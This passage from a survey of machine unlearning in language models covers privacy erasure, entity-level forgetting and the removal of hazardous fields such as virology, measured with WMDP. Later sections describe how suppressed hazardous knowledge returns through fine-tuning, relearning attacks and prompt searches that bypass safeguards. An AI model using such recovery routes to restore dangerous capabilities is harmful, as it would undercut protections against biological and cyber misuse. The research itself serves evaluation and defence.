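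Removing the 5,000 exposed photographs and retraining should therefore have left a rate of 0.1%, but the rate was 0.6% because other photographs had become vulnerable. The effect is named after an onion because removing one layer of vulnerable photographs exposes another. Removing 5,000 random photographs had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The deletion might also have freed the model's capacity to memorise other things, but filling the gap with 5,000 mislabelled images from a different collection did not make the newly vulnerable photographs safe again, which rules out that explanation.

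The likely explanation is that unusual records make others like them harder to detect. Carlini and colleagues took ten of the photographs whose exposure had risen most, leaving out those with duplicates, and measured the attack's advantage over guessing on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing all 5,000 photographs raised it from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 most influential ones for each target produced more than half of that rise. Duplicates have an even stronger effect. For the five photographs they protected most, removing one or two duplicates raised the advantage by 0.42 on average. If text behaves in the same way, deleting a website's copy of the Morvand profile could make the newspaper's copy easier to detect. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines the question for language models and cites earlier work in which unlearning made membership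 inference more accurate on other training examples.

Since Carlini and colleagues retrained from scratch, better unlearning algorithms would not solve the problem. Someone could also exploit it to expose a particular record by requesting the deletion of the records that hide it. And a company cannot safely ignore a deletion request on the grounds that membership inference fails on the record, since later deletions may expose it.

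A defender of the record-level view can answer that the definition never covered the neighbours, which are exactly as exposed as they would have been if the deleted records had never existed. The overall attack rate also fell, from 1.5% to 0.6%, and random deletions did no harm. But real requests may not be random, because, as Carlini and colleagues note, the people whose records are most exposed may be the most likely to ask for deletion. Protecting the others takes a guarantee that covers every record. Differential privacy provides one, but the company has to choose it before training, and it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

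## The view that unlearning means forgetting everything about a person or other entity

Suppose the company deletes every copy of the newspaper's profile and retrains from scratch, which meets the record-level standard. Morvand then asks the new model for her phone number and gets it, because a conference programme in the training data had printed it too. On the entity-level view, her request concerned what the model can tell people about her, whichever file it came from, so the company has not met it while anyone can still get the number from the model.

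Asking her to list the records herself also creates new risks, as *From Anchors to Supervision* points out. To have her number removed through a forget set, she would have to write it down and send it to the company, creating another copy that could leak. The company could not easily check that a file she submitted concerned only her, and a malicious user might submit someone else's data. A request with just a name, plus a short description if several people share the name, is easier to audit.

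What this view lacks is an agreed definition of success. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, propose one that needs no retrained reference. A model processes the names of people it knows differently from invented names such as "Jaime Vasquez", and they count a person as forgotten when the model processes that person's name like an invented one. Let $x$ be a prompt, $e$ the person, and $\phi(x; e)$ the same prompt with an invented name in place of the real one. With $\theta_0$ for the original parameters, $\theta'$ for the new ones and $a$ for the internal activations, the condition is

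$$a(x; \theta') \approx a(\phi(x; e); \theta_0).$$

Yamashita and colleagues reach this state using a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They look for features that respond mostly to known names and features that respond mostly to unknown ones. They then train the model to suppress the known-name features and activate the unknown-name features when it processes the target's name.

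The definition only restricts how a model answers prompts that contain the person's name. $\phi$ does not change other prompts, so the model's answers to them can stay the same. A model could satisfy the definition by treating "Who is Ilka Morvand?" as a question about an unknown person, yet still answer "Ilka Morvand" when a user asks who runs the bat-virus laboratory in Tromsø.

### What the right to erasure covers

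The right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, which the Regulation defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The right's scope therefore depends on whom the data relates to, and it includes Morvand's phone number whichever document the number came from. This favours the entity-level view. But a right to have data erased does not entitle a person to be unknown, and it has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

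The Regulation predates large language models and leaves open whether a model's parameters contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed that question in Opinion 28/2024 and declined to treat models trained on personal data as automatically anonymous. Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if people using any means reasonably available to them are very unlikely to extract such data from it directly and very unlikely to obtain them by querying it. The Opinion deals mainly with anonymity and the lawfulness of training, and it sets no standard for successful unlearning. However, the measures it lists for reducing the risk to individuals include output filters and techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training.

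An erasure right can break the connection between a person's name and some information without deleting the information. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard. Searching his name on Google brought up old newspaper notices about a forced sale of property to recover his debts. The Court held that Google could be obliged to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even where the newspaper had published the page lawfully and kept it online. Other searches could still lead to the page.

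A chatbot's operator can break that connection without changing the model. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that it stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A few other names also triggered the error, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery that he had helped to expose.

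A filter of this kind blocks output about everyone who shares the name. It doesn't remove the model's knowledge, so a question that describes the person without naming them may still get an answer. Hood's case also shows a weakness in the record-level view. ChatGPT apparently made up the accusation by garbling true reports, so an engineer searching the training data for a document that contained it would have found nothing to delete.

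### Building a forget set from a name

To change the model itself, the company needs text to train on, and Morvand has supplied only her name. Ma and colleagues tested this situation by comparing a TOFU author's true question-answer pairs with pairs the model generated from the author's name. They ran the test on Llama2-7B-Chat and the smaller Phi-1.5, removing 20 authors one at a time.

They kept a generated question only if it contained the author's name, and an answer only if the model chose "Yes" for it all five times, with the "Yes" and "No" options in shuffled order.

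They scored the results by TOFU's *forget quality*, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's *truth ratios* with those of the retrained reference. The truth ratio for each question is the average probability of several altered, wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer. Forget quality is close to 0 when the two models clearly differ and higher when the test detects little difference.

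| Method | Llama 2, true pairs | Llama 2, self-generated pairs | Phi-1.5, true pairs | Phi-1.5, self-generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.524 | 0.063 |
| Gradient difference | 0.360 | 0.118 | 0.427 | 0.120 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift on retain text | 0.243 | 0.101 | 0.516 | 0.063 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.298 | 0.277 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
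| NPO with a retain loss | 0.525 | 0.088 | 0.510 | 0.079 |

NPO with a retain loss scored highest on Llama 2 with the true pairs, at 0.525, and lowest with the self-generated ones, at 0.088. On Phi-1.5, its score fell from 0.510 to 0.079, little better than doing nothing. On Llama 2, NPO cut the probabilities of the true answers from 0.99 to 0.03 with the true pairs, but only to 0.51 with the self-generated ones. NPO's updates weaken as the listed answers become unlikely, which may be why it had so little effect on facts missing from the list.

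Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the true answers further, to 0.04, even with self-generated pairs. But it also lowered the probability of the answers about other TOFU authors, who were not meant to be forgotten, from 0.99 to 0.48, while NPO lowered it only to 0.86. Much of gradient ascent's extra forgetting therefore had little to do with the person. Training the model to say "I don't know" again gave similar results with the two sets. It left the true answers with a probability of about 0.35, far more than the other methods did with the true pairs.

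To explain the gap, Ma and colleagues defined *knowledge coverage*, which measures how much of the target set $S_T$ a forget set $S_F$ reaches. They match each pair in the forget set to the most similar pair in the target set, using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|S_T|} \sum_{k \in S_T} M(k),$$

where $M(k)$ is the highest similarity among the forget pairs matched to $k$, or zero if there are none. Suppose the model knows four things about Morvand: her workplace, her phone number, her birthplace and the virus she studies. It generates four questions, three of which turn out to be about her workplace, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one about the virus, with 0.6. Coverage is $(0.9 + 0.6 + 0 + 0)/4$, or about 0.38. The second and third questions about her workplace add nothing.

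The self-generated sets had a coverage of 0.31. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with true ones raised coverage to 0.45, replacing half raised it to 0.60, and replacing three quarters to 0.79. Forget quality rose with coverage for most methods, while the model's score on other knowledge stayed about the same.

A company with a real request has no true pairs to add, so it can only generate more of its own, which turned out to be a poor substitute. Increasing the set from 10 pairs to 40 only raised coverage from 0.21 to 0.41, and the model increasingly repeated itself. Generating 10 pairs took one round of questioning, while generating 40 took almost 36. Going from 30 to 40 pairs added about a seventh as much coverage per round as going from 10 to 20.

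Larger sets improved forgetting, but every method except the "I don't know" training then lost utility, meaning performance on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Ma and colleagues attribute this loss to the additional training steps that a larger set requires. The replacement experiment supports their explanation, because coverage more than tripled without a loss of utility while the set stayed at 20 pairs. The damage therefore comes from the amount of unlearning, not from covering more of the knowledge about the person, and a poorly chosen set needs more unlearning.

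Tests on invented authors may also be misleading about real ones. When Ma and colleagues compared TOFU authors with celebrities from the model's original training data, three of the five methods damaged knowledge of the remaining invented authors much more than other knowledge. Nothing similar happened with the celebrities. Knowledge from a brief fine-tuning seems to be more fragile, so results from TOFU do not carry over directly to people who appear all over the web data used to train a model.

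### Real people as a test

*RWKU* (2024) presents a benchmark built on 200 famous people from Wikipedia. It has 13,131 questions for testing whether a model has forgotten them, about 66 per person. These include 3,268 fill-in-the-blank questions, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial questions, which may use a role play, another language, or a description from which the model must name the person. Another 11,379 questions test closely related knowledge that the model should keep. The questions were filtered using common open models to cover only what such models already know.

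Ma and colleagues object that *RWKU* still tests particular pieces of knowledge rather than the whole entity. It does, but any test has to be a finite list, and *RWKU*'s 66 questions, which include indirect ones, are at least broader than TOFU's 20. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, object to the choice of people. They argue that models are trained on so much text about celebrities that forgetting them is impractical, and that realistic requests come from people with a moderate online presence. They prefer a dataset of people whose Wikipedia pages are the least viewed. Morvand would fit in that dataset. If they are right, poor results on *RWKU* may make entity-level unlearning look harder than it would be for the people most likely to request it.

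### Facts that follow from other facts

A long list of questions can still miss something, because a model that has lost a fact may keep others that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a stricter condition, *deep unlearning*, under which a fact counts as forgotten only if nobody can deduce it from what the model retains.

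Their example is a family. Camila Flores has a child, Wyatt Ross, and this is the fact to remove. To see how the condition works, suppose that a model knows ten facts. Six are about jobs and birthplaces, and the other four are these:

- $k$: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- $m$: Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- $f$: Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.
- $h$: Camila's husband is Xavier.

Two rules connect them:

$$(Y, \text{mother}, X) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

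$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

The fact $k$ follows from $m$ alone by the first rule, and from $h$ and $f$ together by the second. Wu and colleagues call deleting only $k$ superficial unlearning, since anyone who gets the other facts out of the model can deduce $k$.

Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts that the model knows, $\mathcal{R}$ the rules, and $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$ everything that follows from the facts when someone applies the rules as often as possible. A method that removes the set $U$ deeply unlearns $k$ if

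$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R}).$$

In the example, the method has to remove $k$ and $m$, and either $f$ or $h$, because the second rule needs both. There are two smallest solutions, $\{k, m, f\}$ and $\{k, m, h\}$. *Recall* is the share of a smallest solution that the method removed, calculated for the solution it came closest to removing. *Accuracy* is the share of all the other facts that it kept. If a method removes $k$, $f$ and one person's job, it removes two of the three facts in $\{k, m, f\}$, so its recall is 67%. It keeps six of the seven facts outside that set, so its accuracy is 86%. Despite these scores, the target can still be deduced from $m$. Any recall below 100% means that at least one route to the target remains.

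Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules, and fine-tuned four models on the facts. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods. Gradient ascent removed the target fact alone with little loss of accuracy. Deep unlearning was much harder, since a single fact could require the removal of more than ten others. No method reached 80% on both measures. The best, gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, kept 77% of the other facts once its recall had reached 80%. It therefore lost roughly 160 of about 700 facts to forget one, and at 80% recall that fact can usually still be deduced. The larger models did better, perhaps because they represent the links between facts more fully.

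These methods used only the target fact. A retain set would probably have reduced the losses. The rules also have exceptions. Xavier's wife may be Wyatt's stepmother, so the second rule gives only a good guess. In another way the condition is too lenient, because it counts only facts inside the model. A reader who learns from a public register that Camila married Xavier needs only $f$ from the model to make the inference.

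The example supports taking the whole person as the target, although Wu and colleagues do not make this argument. In both rules, every person in the conclusion already appears in one of the premises, so any deduction about Camila must start from a fact that mentions her. If a company removes all of those facts ($k$, $m$ and $h$), nothing about her can be deduced, whatever else the model knows about Xavier and Wyatt. The company then doesn't have to trace every chain of deduction, as it would if it removed single facts. However, it also deletes the identity of Wyatt's mother, even though Wyatt made no request.

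### Methods that aim at the whole entity

Three methods from 2026 try to unlearn the facts that a list leaves out. One changes the forget set, another the model's weights, and the third its activations.

*From Anchors to Supervision* addresses the coverage problem by following associations outward from the person's name. Its method, MAGE, asks the model about the person ten times and records the names, titles and places in the answers. It treats any item that appears in at least 20% of the answers as a memory rather than a random guess. MAGE then asks about the person again with each of these items as a cue, and builds a graph in which heavier links represent stronger associations. Random walks through the graph select pairs of linked items, and the model turns each pair into a question whose answer is the person's name, such as which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014. Walks that avoid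 the person produce a second set of questions, about neighbours that the model should not forget. Any standard unlearning method can train on both sets.

For one TOFU author, this recovered awards, books and a birth year that Ma and colleagues' direct questioning had missed, but it missed the parents' occupations. The comparison with forget sets from other sources used eight celebrities. The table gives the results on Llama-2-7B-chat with plain NPO. Scores measure how much of the correct answer the model still produced, so a good method scores low in the first column and high in the second. ELUDe is a dataset of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages.

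| Source of the forget set | Target person | Related knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Direct questioning, as in Ma and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| RWKU's own questions, from Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| ELUDe | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Direct questioning had no effect here, and MAGE did better than sets written with the help of Wikipedia and a stronger model. But the scores in the second column fell almost as far as those in the first, and accuracy on general trivia dropped from 41% to 17%. With gradient difference, which also trains on the neighbour questions, MAGE removed less knowledge (0.49) and preserved more (0.58).

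In another of its experiments, the researchers varied the share of factually correct statements in the forget set from none to all. Oddly, this made hardly any difference to forgetting. They conclude that a forget set should match what the model has memorised, whether or not it is true. But since every answer in the set is the person's name, the training may mainly teach the model to avoid that name in any context, and false questions would work as well as true ones for that purpose. In that case the method would partly resemble the ChatGPT filter, although it works inside the model.

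**Editing the weights in one direction**

*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* builds on model editing, a family of techniques that change a specific fact by making a small, calculated change to the weights. These techniques treat part of each layer as a memory that maps a *key* (the activations when the model reads "Jackie Chan was born in") to a *value* that leads to the answer. When they are applied separately to many facts about one person, the changes conflict and some facts remain.

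The new method, CAE, collects facts about the person from the database Wikidata, turns them into prompts, adds paraphrases, and keeps the most informative, about 70 per person. For each prompt $j$ it finds a small vector $\delta_j$ which, added to the model's activations $h_j$, makes the model answer that it doesn't know. The vectors must also satisfy a consistency penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \lambda \left\| (h_j + \delta_j) - \frac{1}{j-1} \sum_{i=1}^{j-1} (h_i + \delta_i) \right\|^2,$$

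which draws each altered activation towards the average of the earlier ones. All the facts about the person thus move towards the same place. A formula then gives the change to a layer's weights:

$$\Delta = R K_f^{\top} \left( K_r K_r^{\top} + K_f K_f^{\top} \right)^{-1}.$$

$K_f$ holds the keys for the prompts about the person, and $R$ holds the changes the layer should make to its output for those prompts. $K_r$ holds keys for other text, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The inverse shrinks the change in directions that are common in the keys for ordinary text.

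CAE was tested on 100 people from *RWKU*, removed one at a time from Llama3-8B. It reduced the score on questions about the target from 79.6 to 15.9, compared with 26.2 for NPO and 26.6 for the best earlier editing method. Instructing the model in the prompt to act as if it did not know the person reduced the score to 12.8 without changing the weights, but it also lowered the score on related knowledge from 90.7 to 55.7, whereas CAE lowered it to 72.2. General abilities changed little.

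CAE makes its edit at the last token of the person's name and works less well when that token is missing. On Llama3.1-8B, the model still produced 26% of the answer when the question described the person and asked for the name, compared with about 10% for simple questions.

**Suppressing a signature.** Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, look for the trace that a person leaves in the model's activations whatever the question. They record activations on prompts about the person and on prompts about other people, and take the difference between the averages as the person's *signature*:

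$$\mathbf{d} = \text{mean}(S_{\text{pos}}) - \text{mean}(S_{\text{neg}}).$$

A small module inside the network then splits each activation into a part that lies along the signature and a part at right angles to it. When the first part is unusually large, the module shrinks it and leaves the rest unchanged. Because someone could remove the module, the final step trains the model to behave the same way without it. This training also penalises the model for producing the tokens of the person's name and the original factual answers.

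This method did well on questions that get past a name filter. On Llama-3.1-8B, adversarial questions, including ones that used only an alias or a description, recovered information about the person 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% afterwards. The four other methods tested left that rate at 54% or higher. Questions in other languages and questions that used instructions to pressure the model still recovered information about a third of the time.

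Mahmood and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost the knowledge or merely stopped mentioning it. They added up the probability that the model gave to words associated with the person over the first ten steps of an answer, then divided the total by the original model's. For Llama-3.1-8B the ratio was 0.05. The 3-billion-parameter Llama never named the person in its answers, so it would have passed a test that looked only for the name, but its ratio was 3.06, meaning that it gave the associated words about three times as much probability as before. The measure is limited because it uses output probabilities rather than activations, and it can include tokens of the name that the training had directly penalised. On four musicians from *RWKU*, the score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell only from 0.79 to 0.60. The researchers describe the result as attenuation and don't claim that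 the knowledge was deleted.

### Where one person ends and another begins

All of these methods assume that a company can tell which knowledge belongs to the person. Critics of the entity-level view doubt this, because a fact about one person is usually also a fact about somebody or something else. Bushipaka and colleagues use the example of Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian born in Florence. A model that forgets Varchi should lose his connection with Florence and keep everything else about the city. Deciding what to remove is harder with Camila and Wyatt, because their connection is also an important fact about the person whose information should stay.

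The experiments suggest that it is difficult to remove one entity without damaging knowledge of related ones. CAE lowered the model's score on related knowledge by about a fifth. The researchers also removed five people from one model, one after another. After they had removed the first two, including Bruce Lee, the score for Jackie Chan had already fallen from 0.81 to 0.57. Removing Chan then helped lower the next person's score from 0.85 to 0.26 before the researchers had tried to remove that person. Mahmood and colleagues likewise report that their method can suppress musicians related to the one they targeted.

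One response to the unclear boundary between what to forget and what to keep is to train on better examples of what to keep. Bushipaka and colleagues divide these neighbours into things directly linked to the person, such as Florence, and people who resemble them, such as other Italian historians. They recommend training on both kinds, and pairing each person to be forgotten with their own neighbours rather than random ones. So far the gains from choosing neighbours carefully look modest. When *From Anchors to Supervision* replaced general Wikipedia text with questions about the target's own neighbours, the score on related knowledge rose from 0.56 to 0.58 with the gradient difference method, and forgetting hardly changed.

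The Costeja González ruling suggests another reply, which is to limit what the model answers to particular questions instead of deciding whom each fact belongs to. The Court considered what should come up when somebody searches for his name, so it did not have to decide whether the old notice belonged to him or to the newspaper's archive. A company could likewise bar its model from answering questions about Camila but let it name her as Wyatt's mother when someone asks about Wyatt. This would protect Wyatt's interest in an accurate account of his family, and engineers could test it. But Camila would get less than she would under the entity-level view, because anyone who knew of Wyatt could still find her. If she objects to that answer too, the company has to choose between her request and Wyatt's interest, and no measurement of the model can settle that choice.

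## The view that unlearning means removing a field of knowledge

The company's safety staff want the model to forget virology because they are concerned about what a stranger could do with its help, not because they are acting for anyone who appears in the training data. Deleting Morvand's profile achieves nothing for them if a hundred journal papers also explain how a virus enters human cells. Removing a single fact doesn't matter much either, because a user can often look it up or have the model work it out from other facts. The staff want to remove the model's ability to give expert help with a dangerous subject.

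Most of the text behind that ability is harmless when read alone. Even expert virology, which Li and colleagues would remove because it could help someone develop bioweapons, has many legitimate uses. A record-level request would have to name the papers that the model should not have been trained on, but for almost any single virology paper there is no good reason to do so.

The staff also cannot list the facts, because a field includes conclusions that nobody has written down but that a capable model could reach. The forgetting therefore has to spread beyond the forget set, although the same spread would count as damage for the newspaper's request.

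Supporters of this view acknowledge that expert knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers, especially in computer security. Li and colleagues concentrated on removing offensive knowledge, since a model that forgot biosafety procedures would be less useful and no safer. They also wrote test questions on chemistry, but did not try to remove that knowledge from models because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

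### A test on which the model should guess

The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark has about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about topics that lead up to the dangerous knowledge, are closely related to it or form a part of it. They then removed anything sensitive.

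Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions were a fair substitute for 122 that the biologists had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But the benchmark measures only knowledge, not the ability to use it. A high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan, so a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

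Someone who guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, and this is the score that unlearning should produce. If a model knows the answers to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score $s$ is

$$s = p + \frac{1-p}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 71% corresponds to knowing roughly 61% of the answers, and a score of 28% to knowing roughly 4%. A score far below 25% would also be a failure, because the model would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

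On TOFU, by contrast, the goal is to match a model retrained without the forgotten authors. WMDP has no such model to match, partly for a practical reason. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that a capability may come from records nobody has identified, so a request to remove it has to specify the target and the standard of success. But even a perfect retrained model would be the wrong standard. Suppose the company retrained without any virology papers, and the new model could still produce the same answers from general biology. An unlearned model that behaved identically would meet the record-level standard and be just as dangerous as the original.

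Chance accuracy also has a weakness, because a model that doesn't know the subject may still score above chance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. By the formula above, that score corresponds to knowing 28% of the answers. A model that knows no virology but is good at tests should therefore score well above 25%, and one that scores 25% has probably also lost the ability to use such clues on these questions. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures how probable the model finds each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

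In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) worry more broadly that when nobody has defined the field to be removed, the test questions end up defining it, and researchers can design methods that do well on those questions and little else. Li and colleagues had themselves warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that used no other test of forgetting.

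Unlearning works well by WMDP's own measure. The table gives the percentages of correct answers before and after unlearning. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, should stay the same.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
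| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 71.1 → 28.4 | 47.2 → 26.3 | 63.8 → 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | PINT | – | 53.0 → 27.6 | 75.2 → 75.0 |

The results for CUT, the forerunner of RMU, are Li and colleagues' own. Xu and colleagues reran RMU in January 2026 for *From Domains to Instances*, using WMDP's standard forget text. RMU removed far less with some other texts on the same subjects. Shkabrii and colleagues reported the PINT result in November 2026, as an average of three runs. PINT came within three points of chance and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points, while RMU lowered it by 4.7. However, Shkabrii and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, almost nine times as large as the one in Xu and colleagues' test, and unlearned only cybersecurity from it, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. The MMLU score is also an average over 57 subjects, which can hide serious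 damage to the few closest to the target.

### Bringing the knowledge back

A model that scores near 25% no longer gives the right answers, but it may still contain them. Li and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations of the CUT models, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would bypass the model's safeguards, using one question from each subject. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

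Both tests leave the model's parameters unchanged. Anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, and the knowledge then tends to return. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred training steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo existing protections. The new training text doesn't have to concern the forgotten subject. *Circuit breaking*, which like RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

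*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer open model with 35 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. RMU lowered the model's score on the biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%, but standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised it back to 78.3%.

If the new text does concern the subject, a defender of unlearning can argue that the model has learned the material again, since training on virology would also improve a model that had never been trained on it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment designed to distinguish relearning from the recovery of knowledge that was still in the weights.

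They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the information has really gone, the parameters after unlearning should give no clue to which year is correct. With $\theta$ for the original parameters, $U(\theta)$ for the parameters after unlearning and $Y$ for the correct answer, the condition is

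$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from the outside. They collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another, make the model unlearn all of them, and retrain it on four fifths. Then they test it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining facts give no help with the test facts, any correct answers beyond guesswork must come from information that was in the parameters all along.

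The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, this ratio was at least 88% with every method. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

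They also used invented people with random birthdays to check that the facts were independent. A model that had not previously learned the birthdays was trained on four fifths of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, only a little above chance.

A developer who unlearns virology from a sample of papers relies on the forgetting to spread to the rest of the field. Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts also brings back others. This suggests that the unlearning methods had taught the model something general, such as not answering questions of a certain kind, which a little practice at answering reverses across the field. RMU's loss makes this plausible, since it pushes the model's activations on all forget text towards the same point. An attacker who doesn't have the dangerous facts might therefore be able to recover them by training the model on harmless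 or widely available facts from the same field.

Passing the test would not prove that the knowledge was gone, because a method might also pass by hiding each fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger did have some success against a model that they had trained to hide particular birthdays and not others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test also needs facts that don't imply one another, which are hard to find in a subject whose facts are closely related, and it cannot measure the loss of a skill such as programming.

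The result was different when the model had only recently learned the invented birthdays, in a short fine-tuning run. Retraining then recovered less than 35% of them after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it still recovered most of them after RMU. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make these methods look more durable than they are.

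Whether suppressing knowledge is enough depends on who holds the model's parameters. Li and colleagues had in mind a company that keeps them private. Its users cannot retrain the model unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service, and in that case it can repeat the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning. Suppression may be enough for such a company, but it is not enough for a developer who publishes the parameters, because nobody can recall the copies.

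### Leaving the field out of the training data

A developer can avoid hidden knowledge by keeping the field out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They drew a list of terms, such as "pathogen", from papers on hazardous biology and flagged any document that contained two or more of them. The stronger version of their filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weaker version did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage it dropped only the flagged documents that a small classifier labeled hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training.

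The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability. On the version of WMDP without visible answer options, they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered-out subjects. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles, which had undone the effect of circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

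O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. An attacker with the skill and equipment to run a hundred steps can run thousands more with little extra effort. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good text to be the bigger obstacle, since genuinely dangerous material is harder to assemble than the papers behind WMDP.

They also added false biology to the training data, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

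Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. Someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help, though the model could still explain it to a novice. Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge, not for tendencies. Models trained without toxic text resisted retraining no more consistently than unfiltered ones.

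A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart are the closest thing to a retrained reference for a whole field. A researcher can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one, which was never trained on the removed documents. The models are public, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this use. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking. Chance accuracy is therefore a problematic goal, because a treated model can score lower than one that was never trained on the documents.

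The filtered models are only an approximate reference. Someone still has to decide where the field ends, and O'Brien and colleagues made most of these decisions with a list of terms. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the filter also removed harmless documents. To keep the total amount of training text the same, they repeated some of the remaining text. The filter also removes whole documents, so if the two paragraphs on cell entry in Morvand's profile contained two of the listed terms, the stronger filter would remove the entire article, including the parts unrelated to virology.

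### Confining the field to a removable part

Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser filter would keep more harmless text but also let more of the field through. Shilov and colleagues instead propose selective gradient masking, which trains on all the data but steers knowledge of the field into one small part of the network, which the developer deletes at the end.

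Before training starts, the developer reserves a small share of each layer for the field. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, and 64 of 4,096 other hidden units. Training then depends on how a classifier has labelled each document:

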